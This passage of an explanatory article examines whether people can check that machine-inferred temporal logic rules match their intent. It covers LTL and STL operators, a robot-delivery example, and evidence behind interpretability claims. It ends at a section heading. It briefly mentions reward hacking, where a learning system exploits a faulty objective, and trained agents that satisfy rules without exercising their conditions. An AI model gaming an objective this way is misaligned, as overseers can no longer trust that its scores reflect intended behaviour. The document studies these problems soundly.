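# Can people tell whether a machine-inferred temporal logic rule matches what they meant?

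## Temporal logic rules, how machines infer them, and what it means to validate one

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must be true at which moments of a behavior. Amir Pnueli brought it to the study of programs in 1977. Engineers have since used it to check software and hardware and, more recently, to give robots their tasks. A temporal logic formula is a rule that divides all possible behaviors into those it allows and those it forbids. Many papers call such a rule a "specification".

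Writing temporal logic rules by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have built programs that infer them from demonstrations of a task, examples marked good or bad, or an instruction in English. Papers on these programs often describe the inferred rules as interpretable, on the assumption that a person can read a rule, see whether it matches what they meant, and reject it if it doesn't. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do this.

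### Traces and operators

A trace is one recorded or imagined behavior, written as a sequence of states. In linear temporal logic (LTL), each state is the set of basic statements that are true at that step. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a primer for roboticists, uses a floor plan with a lab, a kitchen and a wifi router as an example. A robot that leaves its charger and drives to the kitchen produces a trace beginning {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. Statements can also describe things other than the robot's position, such as "There is a cup on the table", which can become true or false when a person moves the cup.

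LTL joins basic statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds four operators for time. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to measured quantities, such as distance or speed, and gives its time operators a window counted from the current moment.

| Operator | Reading in LTL | Reading in STL with a window [a,b] |
|---|---|---|
| G x ("always") | x holds at every step | x holds at every moment from a to b |
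| F x ("eventually") | x holds at some step, now or later | x holds at some moment from a to b |
| X x ("next") | x holds at the next step | no counterpart |
| x U y ("until") | y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before it | y holds at some moment from a to b, and x holds up to that moment |

In signal temporal logic (STL), F[0,30] *goal* means "reach the goal within 30 steps". STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a rule. For the rule "always stay within wifi range", robustness is the robot's margin at its worst moment, and it is negative if the robot ever leaves that range. For an "eventually" rule, it is the margin at the best moment in the window.

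"Until" needs the most care. Under the definition in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a trace satisfies x U y from step t exactly when y holds at some step j, at t or later, and x holds at every step from t to j − 1. So y must eventually hold, and x must hold until it does. The definition puts no condition on x at step j or afterwards, which trained readers still get wrong. The other two long-range operators are defined from "until". F x is "true until x", and G x is "not eventually not x".

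Most useful rules nest operators. G F *kitchen* requires the robot to return to the kitchen again and again. G(*request* → F *response*) requires a response to follow every request. F(*kitchen* and F *fridge*) requires the robot to visit the kitchen and, at the same time or later, the fridge.

The order of the symbols matters, and even specialists explaining the notation to newcomers can get it wrong in print. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot is meant to stay off an epoxy floor, but the last part of the formula is "not G *epoxy*", which means "the robot is not always on the epoxy". A robot that starts anywhere else satisfies this at once and may then drive over the epoxy indefinitely. The correct form is "G not *epoxy*", and the error may be only a typesetting slip. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, a study of how people check rules, print the definition of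 "until" with its two halves exchanged, though this was harmless because the experiment used only G and F.

Textbook LTL assumes that traces run forever, but a demonstration ends. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues compare the infinite and finite versions of LTL in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. In the finite version, X x also requires that a next step exist, so G X x, which an infinite trace can satisfy, becomes impossible to satisfy because the last step has no successor.

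### A cup, a wet floor and three rules

Suppose a robot must deliver a cup to a counter and may not cross a wet patch of floor before delivering it. Once the cup is on the counter, the robot may go where it likes. That is the intent, meaning the set of behaviors the person would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. The person demonstrates the task several times and always walks straight to the counter, over dry floor. At least three rules fit every one of these demonstrations:

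- F *deliver*, or "eventually deliver". This rule is too loose, because it also allows the robot to carry the cup across the wet floor on its way.
- (not *wet*) U *deliver*, or "not wet until deliver". This rule is correct.
- (G not *wet*) and (F *deliver*), or "never wet, and eventually deliver". This rule is too strict, because it forbids the robot to cross the wet floor even after the delivery, which the person would not mind.

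Two behaviors would distinguish the rules: the robot crossing the wet floor before it delivers, and crossing it afterward. Nobody demonstrated either, because the natural route was over dry floor.

### How a program arrives at a rule

Neider and Roy's (2025) survey, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describes the standard set-up. A program is given a sample of traces, some labelled desirable and some undesirable, and searches for the smallest rule that allows every desirable trace and forbids every undesirable one. If the rule didn't have to be small, the problem would be trivial, because one can always write a long formula that lists the differences between the desirable and undesirable traces, which fits the sample perfectly but captures no pattern.

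Demonstrations usually supply only good examples, since undesirable traces can be dangerous to collect when the system is a car or a medical device. With good examples alone, the smallest consistent rule is "true", which allows everything. The program then needs some other criterion for choosing among the rules that fit, and that criterion can determine which mistake it makes. Neider and Roy measure a formula's size by counting its distinct parts, so "eventually deliver" has size two, "not wet until deliver" four, and "never wet, and eventually deliver" six. A program that prefers the smallest of the three picks the loosest rule. Roy and colleagues, in earlier work that the survey describes, instead look for a rule within a size limit such that no stricter rule within the limit also fits. With a limit of six or more, their method could never return the correct rule for the cup, "not wet until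 deliver", because "never wet, and eventually deliver" also fits and is stricter. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) also favors stricter rules, giving the more restrictive of two rules the higher likelihood when the data conform to both. The correct rule is between the other two in strictness, and neither preference by itself selects it.

The cup example is invented, but several papers use a similar one, a grid world in which a robot must reach a recharging tile, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it has stepped in water. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), a program recovered the drying requirement exactly from five demonstrations, choosing among 930 candidate rules. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), a program that learned a reward scheme, not a formula, for the same world did not learn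 that recharging while wet earns nothing. The resulting agent still performed well because no water lay on the best route, so watching it would not have revealed the error.

A demonstration in which something goes wrong can give the learner information it would otherwise lack. In *L*LM* (2024), wind sometimes pushes a robot off its path. After one such slip, the robot detours to dry itself, which implies that the direct path was forbidden. The learner also received an English description of the task that deliberately left out the drying requirement. Neither the demonstrations nor the description alone was enough to recover the task consistently.

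More examples help only up to a point. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) asks when a finite set of labelled traces can single out one formula among all those that a given set of operators can build. For finite traces and most sets of operators, it cannot. In the simplest case, which applies to the cup example, no finite collection of traces separates "eventually deliver" from every rule of the form "deliver within n steps", because some n always exceeds the longest delay in the collection. Sensor faults and lost data also leave many real traces wrong or incomplete, so the program in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) looks for a rule that fits at least one plausible reconstruction of each trace.

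Giving the instruction in English avoids the problem of examples but introduces ambiguity. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, take the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If "while avoiding A" applies only to reaching C, a robot may drive through A on its way to B. If it applies to the whole command, the robot may not enter A at all. Both readings are grammatical, and they yield different STL rules. Most translation programs return one rule without mentioning the other, whereas Fushimi and colleagues return both, with scores. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a program generates several candidate formulas and traces that distinguish them, and panels of language models judge whether each trace fits the meaning of the English text. This can catch a bad translation but cannot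 supply a condition that the person had in mind and never wrote, because the judges work from the same text.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system obeys its rule, from validation, which checks whether the rule is what the person wanted. NASA's systems engineering handbook expresses the distinction as two questions about a product, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" For validation, the IEEE's software standard, as quoted in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, requires evidence that the software and its associated products "solve the right problem" and satisfy user needs. Hurley and colleagues note some disagreement about whether the two activities are distinct, but the distinction is easy to draw for inferred rules.

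Verification checks whether B, the set of traces the robot can produce, lies inside R, the set its rule allows. A computer can often do this, sometimes with a mathematical proof, because the rule and the model of the robot are both precise. Validation compares R with I, the set of traces that match the intent. The rule is correct if R and I are equal, too loose if R contains a trace outside I, and too strict if I contains a trace outside R. A rule can be both too loose and too strict. No program can make this comparison unaided, because the intent exists only in somebody's head.

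In the cup example, suppose the program returns "eventually deliver", and an engineer correctly proves that the robot always satisfies it. The robot may still carry the cup over the wet floor, and further verification will not expose the fault, because crossing the floor does not violate the rule. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. They cite no count to support this expert judgment, but if it is even roughly right, most of the danger comes from failures of validation.

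### What a reviewer sees and what a reviewer decides

A person asked to validate a rule may get it in any of three forms.

The plainest form is the formula itself, which is short in the cup example. Formulas that programs actually infer tend to be harder to read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote one from the literature as a simple case. It requires that either a quantity z stay below 1.69 from step 470 to 491 and a speed stay at or above 3.31 from step 473 to 490, or else that z fail to stay below 1.69 and another quantity, y, drop below 10.54 at some step from 473 to 491. Every symbol has an exact meaning, but it is hard to picture from the formula what a robot obeying it would do.

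The usual alternative is an English paraphrase, such as "the robot stays off the wet floor until it delivers the cup, and it does deliver it". In their experiment, Siu and colleagues used a more rigid version that replaced the symbols with words, put each condition on its own line, and indented lines to show nesting. They also drew the same rules as decision trees. These layouts preserve the structure of the formula. A flowing sentence reads better but may lose that structure, as happened in the other direction, from English to formula, with the command about A, B and C.

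The reviewer may instead see example behaviors, drawn as paths on a map or written as sequences of states. For the cup, these would be a path that goes straight to the counter, one that crosses the wet floor first, and one that crosses it afterwards. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool that shows people traces on which several candidate rules disagree and has them accept or reject each one. Hurley and colleagues had some participants draw the paths themselves.

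These forms require different kinds of reasoning. Someone looking at one path only has to compare a single behavior with what they want, which takes no knowledge of logic. Trace matching, which is deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given rule, requires knowing the operators but still concerns a single behavior. Someone validating a formula or a paraphrase has to consider everything the rule allows, including behaviors nobody has thought of, and check whether any of it is unwanted. They also have to consider every behavior they would accept and check whether the rule forbids any of them.

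The main experiments test a narrower question than that. Siu and colleagues showed people a rule and a starting position in a game of capture the flag and offered three answers: the rule is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses the game. Hurley and colleagues asked only whether the rule guaranteed a win. In both, a rule is valid when every behavior it allows wins, even if it forbids other ways of winning. By that standard, "never wet, and eventually deliver" would be valid. The standard is defensible on safety grounds, because if B lies inside R and R lies inside I, the robot never does anything unwanted. But if the floor between the counter and the charger is wet, a robot following this stricter rule delivers the cup and then can't return to its charger.

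## The claim that logical rules are interpretable, and the support cited for it

Researchers who infer logical rules generally expect a person reading a rule to notice problems with it, such as that a robot following the stricter rule can't get back to its charger. This expectation is a large part of their case for learning a formula instead of training a neural network to do the same job. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, are unusually open about how little supports it. Their program infers LTL rules from traces labelled good or bad, and they call it a "premise" of the paper that LTL is more interpretable than other formal languages or than automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows. They write that the wide use of LTL by non-experts supports this "in small measure", and that the operators turn easily into English,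 as in "Always have-key".

Camacho and McIlraith also compare six simple formulas, such as "p until q", with their matching automata, which had only three or four states but between 24 and 32 arrows. They consider that too many for a person to interpret easily. The comparison favors the formulas because it counts a separate arrow for each of the eight true/false combinations of three basic statements. Merging arrows with the same start and end would leave only five for "p until q".

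Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) go further in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. They make the same claim, although they wrote their temporal logic rules by hand rather than inferring them by machine, and used them to have two robots cook and serve hot dogs. They call a reward interpretable if one can easily understand what it represents and knows how to improve it. They say their language has this property "from the beginning" because it is "very similar to plain English". They expect this to bring the system's objective closer to human intent and to reduce reward hacking, in which a learning system earns a high score by exploiting a faulty objective.

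Even when a rule is put in plain English, a reader may still have to work out what it allows, as their serving rule shows. In words, the robot must eventually serve, and must not serve until it detects a hot dog and a customer. Read literally, this also allows the robot to detect both, wait until the customer has left, and then serve. The full formula may rule this out, but the experiment couldn't have shown whether it does, because Li and colleagues counted a run as successful when it satisfied the rule.

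Bombara and Belta (2021) also make this claim, for formulas learned with decision trees. In *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, they build a tree in which each node tests a trace against one simple STL formula, such as whether a sensor reading stays below some value between two times. They then convert the tree into a single formula. They write that STL formulas have "precise meaning" and that human experts can interpret them. One of their cases is a simulated gasoline engine, with 600 normal runs and 600 in which an oxygen sensor, a pressure sensor or both gave false readings. The first formula their program learned had five parts. Pruning cut it to two: the oxygen reading stays above 0.285 from 47.7 to 59.7 seconds, and below 0.937 from 8.45 to 59.5 seconds. The shorter formula misclassified 1.67% of the test runs, compared with 2.50% for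 the longer one, and Bombara and Belta call it more interpretable.

The formula is easier to read, but it leaves out the pressure sensor, and 200 of the faulty runs had a fault only in that sensor. It must catch most of those through their effect on the oxygen reading, and a reader would need to know a lot about engines to work out when that effect would be too small to show.

Papers from 2026 still make the claim. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) give a video of a task to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text. The model writes a set of STL rules, which supply the reward for training a robot. The paper describes the result as "interpretable at every stage". A program fits the rules' distances and time limits to successful robot runs, then discards any rule that a second batch of successful runs contradicts. This can remove a rule that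 is too strict, but a reader has to catch one that is too loose, because neither batch includes failures. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) describes work that infers "interpretable logical specifications" from demonstrations as a complement to opaque neural policies. Fahim and colleagues call it essential to learn an interpretable specification, but the purposes they name are verification and the automatic construction of controllers, which computers carry out and which depend more on precision than on readability.

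Some proposals for AI safety depend on specifications too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a world model that describes the AI system's environment, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee of how far the system satisfies the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research programs of this kind under the heading of guaranteed safety by design. The guarantee covers only how far the system satisfies the specification, so someone still has to check that the specification matches what people intended. Because the specification is written in terms of the world model, a reader who can't understand the model can't check the specification either. The 2024 proposal calls for the relevant parts of the model to be auditable, or for people to be able to monitor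 them while the system runs.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes LIMP, a system that translates an instruction into an LTL rule and plans a robot's actions from it. The paper states that the plan is correct only relative to the translated rule, the system's matching of words to objects, and its model of the robot's actions. People have to inspect the translation and the matching to judge whether they express what the user wanted. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, that researchers understand little about how to validate specifications against a user's intent.

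### What "interpretable" can mean

Few of these papers define the word, and it can mean at least four things, which call for different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a rule is interpretable if its symbols have fixed meanings. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. Their system predicts how a grid world will change, and each number in its representation of the world is the degree to which a named concept is true, such as "the agent is in this cell". They say this allows "direct human interpretation". People supply the temporal rules over those concepts. The definitions of the logic are enough to establish interpretability in this sense without an experiment on readers, but they don't establish that the symbols match the world.

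One of Andreoni and colleagues' rules is that if the agent moves right and stays in the same cell, the next cell is a wall. During training, the network that recognizes concepts in images could satisfy this rule by never recognizing the agent, and Andreoni and colleagues had to prevent this. A person reading the rule would have seen nothing wrong with it.

"Interpretable" often means little more than short. *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) refers to "succinct human-interpretable descriptions from examples". *Guided by Stars* (2025) simplifies formulas after learning them, partly by rewriting them into equivalent forms, to make them more interpretable. Proponents admit that many formulas fail this test. According to *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024), existing programs often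 produce formulas so verbose and complex that they are less interpretable.

Some human evidence suggests that people like short formulas. In *RESTL* (2025), a study of translation from English into STL, annotators consistently preferred the output of a program trained with a reward for keeping its formulas close in length to a reference answer. The paper credits that reward for the formulas' readability. But the annotators' preference doesn't show that they could find faults in the formulas.

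A short formula can also leave out most of what a reader wants to know. Camacho and McIlraith trained their program to recognize one of four ways of shipping five orders, each with a different fixed sequence. Most of the learned formulas had size three, counting a negated statement as one part. One formula that scored perfectly requires only that order 5 stay unshipped until a condition called "stacks avail n4" holds. It does not constrain the sequence of the other four orders, so it would be a very loose task rule for a robot. Camacho and McIlraith remark that such formulas separate the target behavior from the others without describing it.

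Hurley and colleagues argue that the kind of interpretability that matters for validation is a strong ability to predict a system's behavior. They borrow a scheme from Sanneman and Shah, in which users may need to perceive what a system is doing, comprehend it, or predict what it will do.

Even prediction isn't quite enough to make a rule auditable, because a reviewer must also be able to find the rule's faults by inspecting it. For example, the rule "eventually deliver" lets the robot carry the cup over the wet floor. The rule is very short and its symbols have exact meanings. A reader can predict that the robot will deliver the cup and, if asked whether it might cross the wet floor on the way, can correctly answer that it might. But an audit depends on the reader thinking of the wet floor without being asked.

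### One inferred formula

The four lines below show in symbols the "simple case" that Siu and colleagues quote, with its conditions on z, y and a speed. The rule comes from *Inferring Temporal Logic Properties from Data using Boosted Decision Trees* (2021), where a program learned it from 300 simulated driving traces to tell whether a pedestrian is crossing.

- φ = (φ1 ∧ φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ3)
- φ1 = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
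- φ2 = G[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
- φ3 = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)

The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and φ1, φ2 and φ3 name the parts of the rule. A reviewer first has to see that only the speed v_y matters if φ1 holds, and only y matters if φ1 fails at even one step.

One trace violates the formula even though z never rises above 1.6 and the speed is 3.4 throughout, except for a dip to 3.3 at step 480. Another satisfies it with z touching 1.7 at step 470, a speed of zero throughout, and y at 10.5 at step 473. Nothing before step 470 affects either result.

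A patient reader who knows the definitions of the operators can work out which traces the formula allows. To judge whether the formula is right, a reviewer would also have to know what z, y and v_y measure, why a threshold of 1.69 should matter for a pedestrian, and whether the pattern would hold on another road.

The English explanation in the 2021 paper, written by people who had the data, covers only the first branch, φ1 with φ2, and leaves out φ3. Siu and colleagues complain that researchers write such explanations by hand, ad hoc, to present a paper. A reviewer who gets a formula straight from the program wouldn't have even a partial explanation.

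### How much support the papers cite

Siu and colleagues also counted how many of the papers that claim interpretability offer support for the claim. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2012 to 2022, using the phrase "temporal logic" together with any of the words "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers. They excluded a review article and kept the 25 papers that either claimed people can interpret formal rules or used such rules inside an automated process to make it more interpretable.

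Siu and colleagues adapted their scoring from a 2017 study of explainable AI papers by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg. A paper earned one point for citing social-science work to show that its way of making rules interpretable suits human readers, and two points if it also built that work into its algorithm. Twenty-two papers earned nothing, three earned one point, and none earned two. A paper could earn a separate point if people other than its authors interpreted the rules its method produced, but none did. Siu and colleagues found only one explicit attempt to improve the interpretability of learned rules, by inferring more concise decision trees. They consider this a reasonable heuristic but note that the paper gave no evidence that it works.

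The finding that nobody tested the claim is more reliable than the finding about citations, because it is easier to see whether a paper includes an experiment with people than to judge whether a citation supports a method. Siu and colleagues don't list the 25 papers, so nobody can rescore them, and they don't report how closely separate raters agreed.

The sample is also narrow. It comes from one query in one database, scored by one team, and the query could miss papers that called their rules "understandable" or "human-readable". If the 25 papers were a random draw from a literature in which 11% of papers had tested their rules on people, the chance of drawing no such paper would be 0.89 to the 25th power, or about 5%. So a modest number of papers outside the sample could have tested their rules on people.

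Hurley and colleagues restate the result as approximately 10% of papers citing any support, though 3 of 25 is 12%. They describe the count as a survey of a decade of temporal logic papers that claimed interpretability, but a single query cannot cover that much. They also cite six papers that, they say, all show that a program learned a policy but offer no evidence that people can interpret it. Siu is an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

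This habit extends beyond temporal logic. Hurley and colleagues report that most of the explainable AI papers examined in the 2017 study neither cited social-science work to support their designs nor backed their conclusions with data on interpretability. An untested claim may still be true, and Siu and colleagues later tested this one on 62 people.

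## Why one good example cannot show that a rule is right

Siu and colleagues gave their 62 participants a task that would be hard in any notation, because a person has to accept every trace a rule allows before approving it. For the cup robot, approving "eventually deliver" means accepting every possible behavior that includes a delivery. One trace in which the robot crosses the wet floor before delivering is enough to reject the rule, however many acceptable deliveries it also allows.

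A delivery straight over dry floor shows much less, because it also satisfies the correct rule, "not wet until deliver", and the strict one, "never wet, and eventually deliver". Someone who sees only this trace can't tell which of the three rules they are approving. In *Confirmation, Discontinuation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, a psychology paper about how people test guesses, Klayman and Ha (1987) write that there are "only conclusive falsifications, no conclusive verifications". Hurley and colleagues built this asymmetry into their experiment by requiring some participants to draw three winning traces before calling a rule valid, but only one losing trace before calling it invalid. They describe the losing trace as effectively a proof by contradiction and acknowledge that three winning traces are not an exhaustive search.

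Checking every possible trace would prove a rule right, but this can rarely be done. If each step of a trace can be one of three things, there are 27 traces of three steps, and a patient person could check them all. At 30 steps, the time limit in Hurley and colleagues' game, there are about 206 trillion. A rule with no time limit usually allows infinitely many traces.

### Counting the cup's traces

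In the three-step version, each step is "wet" (the robot is on the wet floor), "deliver" (it puts the cup on the counter) or "neither".

"Eventually deliver" allows every trace with at least one delivery. Eight of the 27 traces have none, because all three steps are "wet" or "neither", so the rule allows the other 19. The correct rule requires a delivery before any wet step, and any steps after that delivery can be anything. It therefore allows nine traces that start with "deliver", three that start with "neither, deliver", and the trace "neither, neither, deliver", for a total of 13. The strict rule permits only "deliver" and "neither", with at least one delivery, so it allows seven.

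| Rule | Traces allowed, of 27 | Allowed but unwanted | Forbidden but wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually deliver | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Not wet until deliver | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Never wet, and eventually deliver | 7 | 0 | 6 |

In the six unwanted traces, the robot steps in the wet before it delivers, as in "neither, wet, deliver". In the six traces that the strict rule wrongly forbids, it delivers before it steps in the wet, as in "neither, deliver, wet".

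### Checking in the other direction

A reviewer could study all seven traces that the strict rule allows, find nothing wrong, and approve the rule. But the person would have accepted six of the 20 traces it forbids. The errors in "eventually deliver" are instead among the traces it allows. The eight traces it forbids all lack a delivery, so a reviewer who looked only at those would find no fault.

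Klayman and Ha describe the same structure in a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The experimenter has a rule about triples of numbers in mind and says that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Most people guess something like "increasing by 2", test the guess with triples such as 6, 8, 10, and hear "yes" every time. The real rule is "increasing numbers", so their guess is too strict. No triple that fits the guess can reveal this. They would have to try one that doesn't fit it, such as 2, 4, 7. If the real rule were "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would be too loose, and only a triple that fits the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, could reveal the error.

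People in these experiments mostly tested cases that they expected to fit. Klayman and Ha think this is often a reasonable habit. It suits a reviewer worried about safety, because dangerous behavior has to be among the traces that the rule allows, but it does not check whether the rule is too strict. People did much better when Tweney and colleagues told them that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED", where MED covered all the triples that broke the original rule. They then treated MED as a rule of its own and tried triples that they expected to fit it. A reviewer might also benefit from seeing a separate list of what a robot will never do, though guessing number rules differs from reading formulas.

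Papers disagree about which of the two faults makes a specification unsound and which makes it incomplete. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a formula sound if everything it allows is intended, and complete if it allows everything intended. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reverses the two definitions. *SpecRL* (2026) compares the specification with a program instead of with anybody's intent, so a specification can pass both of its tests while the program does the wrong thing. Its example of a flawed specification, for a program that finds the largest number in a list, has both faults. It accepts any sufficiently large number as the answer, and it rules out empty lists, which the program can handle.

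### Why a computer cannot do the check alone

If the person had written the intent as a formula, a computer could search for a trace that satisfies "rule and not intent". Any such trace shows that the rule is too loose. For the cup, the query would be "eventually deliver, and not (not wet until deliver)", and the trace "wet, deliver" satisfies it. The query "intent and not rule" finds traces that the rule wrongly forbids. If no trace satisfies either query, the rule matches the intent.

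A computer can always decide whether some trace satisfies an LTL formula. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that this problem is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which time operators the formula may use, and *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) starts from their result. With "until" among the operators, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that no problem solvable within such memory is essentially harder. Long formulas can take a very long time to check, but the cup rules are short.

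The computer doesn't have the second formula because, as Dai and colleagues and Lahiri both point out, only the user knows the intent. Asking the user to write the intent in logic doesn't help much, since someone who could do so reliably would have little need for a program that infers rules, and the user's formula could be wrong too.

Programs can still compare formulas, as Prasad and colleagues do when they compute traces that distinguish rival rules. Dai and colleagues have a language model write the same specification in two artificial languages with different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. They designed this method for cases where a model keeps making the same mistake. In one such case, a program must return the largest position at which a list goes down, or −1 if it never does. The model's most common specification, which it wrote in 8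 of 30 attempts, also allowed −1 for lists that do go down. It accepted the right answer in every example Dai and colleagues checked, just as "eventually deliver" accepts every tidy delivery. The correct version came up only five times, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher with the two-language check than with the best of three simpler methods on one set of programming tasks, and 42.9% higher on another. But like the judges in *NeuroSTAR*, both versions depend on the same English text, so they will usually leave out whatever it leaves out.

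A computer could have answered every question in the experiments on people. Hurley and colleagues say that the winning conditions of their game are easy to code, and that they chose these conditions so that each question would have an objectively right answer. The game stands in for intents that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

### How many examples it takes

Suppose a share p of the traces that a rule allows are unwanted. A trace drawn at random from the allowed ones looks fine with probability 1 − p. If someone draws k traces independently, the chance that all of them look fine is

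(1 − p)^k

For "eventually deliver" in the three-step world, p is 6/19, or about 32%. The chance that three random examples all look fine is (13/19)^3, also about 32%, so a reviewer who judges every example perfectly will still approve this badly flawed rule about one time in three. Requiring the three examples to be different lowers this only to about 30%.

Smaller faults are much harder to catch. If 5% of the allowed traces are unwanted, three examples will include no unwanted trace 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs 59 examples, the smallest k for which 0.95^k is below 0.05. If only 1% are unwanted, the reviewer needs 299. In general, the number needed is about 3/p, where p is the fraction of allowed traces that are unwanted. Few people will look carefully at even 59 robot paths for one rule.

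The formula also assumes that someone can draw allowed traces at random, and p depends on how they do it. With ten steps instead of three, and every trace equally likely, nearly half of the traces that "eventually deliver" allows are unwanted, because a robot wandering at random is about equally likely to reach the wet floor or the counter first. Real robots don't wander at random, so p has to be the chance that the method used to choose the examples produces a bad trace. If a planner always draws the shortest route, and that route is dry, p is zero and no number of examples will include a bad trace.

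Examples that imitate the demonstrations have the same weakness. The person demonstrated the task properly, so a faithful imitation will also be acceptable and can't show that the rule is too loose. It is also unlikely to show that the rule is too strict, because the program chose the rule to fit the demonstrations, so the rule will probably accept similar traces. Typical examples are therefore worse tests than random ones, even though they look like what the person asked for.

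Deliberately changing one step of a demonstration is more likely than random drawing, at least in this tiny world, to produce a trace where the robot steps in the wet before delivering. If the demonstration is "neither, neither, deliver", there are six ways to change one step. Four of the altered traces still include a delivery, and in two of those four the robot steps in the wet first.

Hurley and colleagues suggest using the robustness score to find traces that only just satisfy an STL rule, and showing those to people. This should work well when a threshold is slightly off, but it looks less promising when a whole condition is missing. In a trace that only just satisfies "eventually deliver within 30 steps", the robot arrives at the last moment or leaves the cup at the very edge of the counter. The score doesn't depend on the wet floor, because the rule doesn't mention it.

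### Rules that hold because nothing happened

Many useful rules have the form "if A then B", and any trace in which A never happens satisfies them. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the standard example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of a system that never receives a request. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. The paper proposes looking for an "interesting witness", a trace that satisfies the rule and contains a request.

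A trace with no request doesn't help a reviewer choose between "every request is eventually followed by a grant" and "no request is ever followed by a grant", because it satisfies both. If one trace in 50 contains a request, three random traces will contain none about 94% of the time, and a reviewer would need 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) shows how easily a trained agent can satisfy a rule without testing every part of it. In a grid world called FrozenLake, an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and if it enters an "act" square it must later visit a "reset" square. One eight-move path goes through both squares, while another avoids the act square. Both satisfy the rule and earn the same reward. Bacchiani distinguishes them by checking whether each path would still satisfy the rule if resetting were impossible.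 If it would, the reset requirement made no difference to whether that path satisfied the rule. This happened more often, on the whole, with agents rewarded only for satisfying the whole rule than with other equally successful agents.

In a taxi version, the agent had to revisit a maintenance point whenever a warning came on. Every agent Bacchiani trained learned to avoid the warning. None of them did anything wrong, but their perfect scores don't show what they would do if a warning did come on. For cases like FrozenLake, where an agent could have triggered the condition and didn't, Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger.

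Some empty parts of a formula can be found before anyone builds a system. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues look for a part that can be replaced with anything without changing which traces the formula allows. Their example joins "whenever busy, eventually grant" to "whenever not busy, eventually grant". Together these amount to "grant again and again", so "busy" has no effect. A computer can find such parts without knowing the intent, by testing whether any trace satisfies the original formula but not the altered one. This is the same kind of query as "rule and not intent". The reviewer learns that something is odd but still has to say what "busy" was for. The check also passes "every request is eventually followed by a grant", because that rule constrains any system that gets requests.

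Experienced readers also miss empty satisfaction. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty result has no elements to break either condition. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed the specification by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them. Such a check can test both whether a specification accepts correct outputs and whether it rejects wrong ones, but only for the chosen examples and alterations.

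The same logic applies to a rule that no behavior can satisfy, such as "always stay at the charger, and eventually deliver" when the charger is nowhere near the counter. This rule passes the test that every allowed behavior be acceptable, because it allows none, but a robot with this rule has no plan to follow. Siu and colleagues gave participants a separate answer for such rules, so participants had to look for one good trace as well as for bad ones.

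## People judging a rule shown as a formula, as English text or as a decision tree

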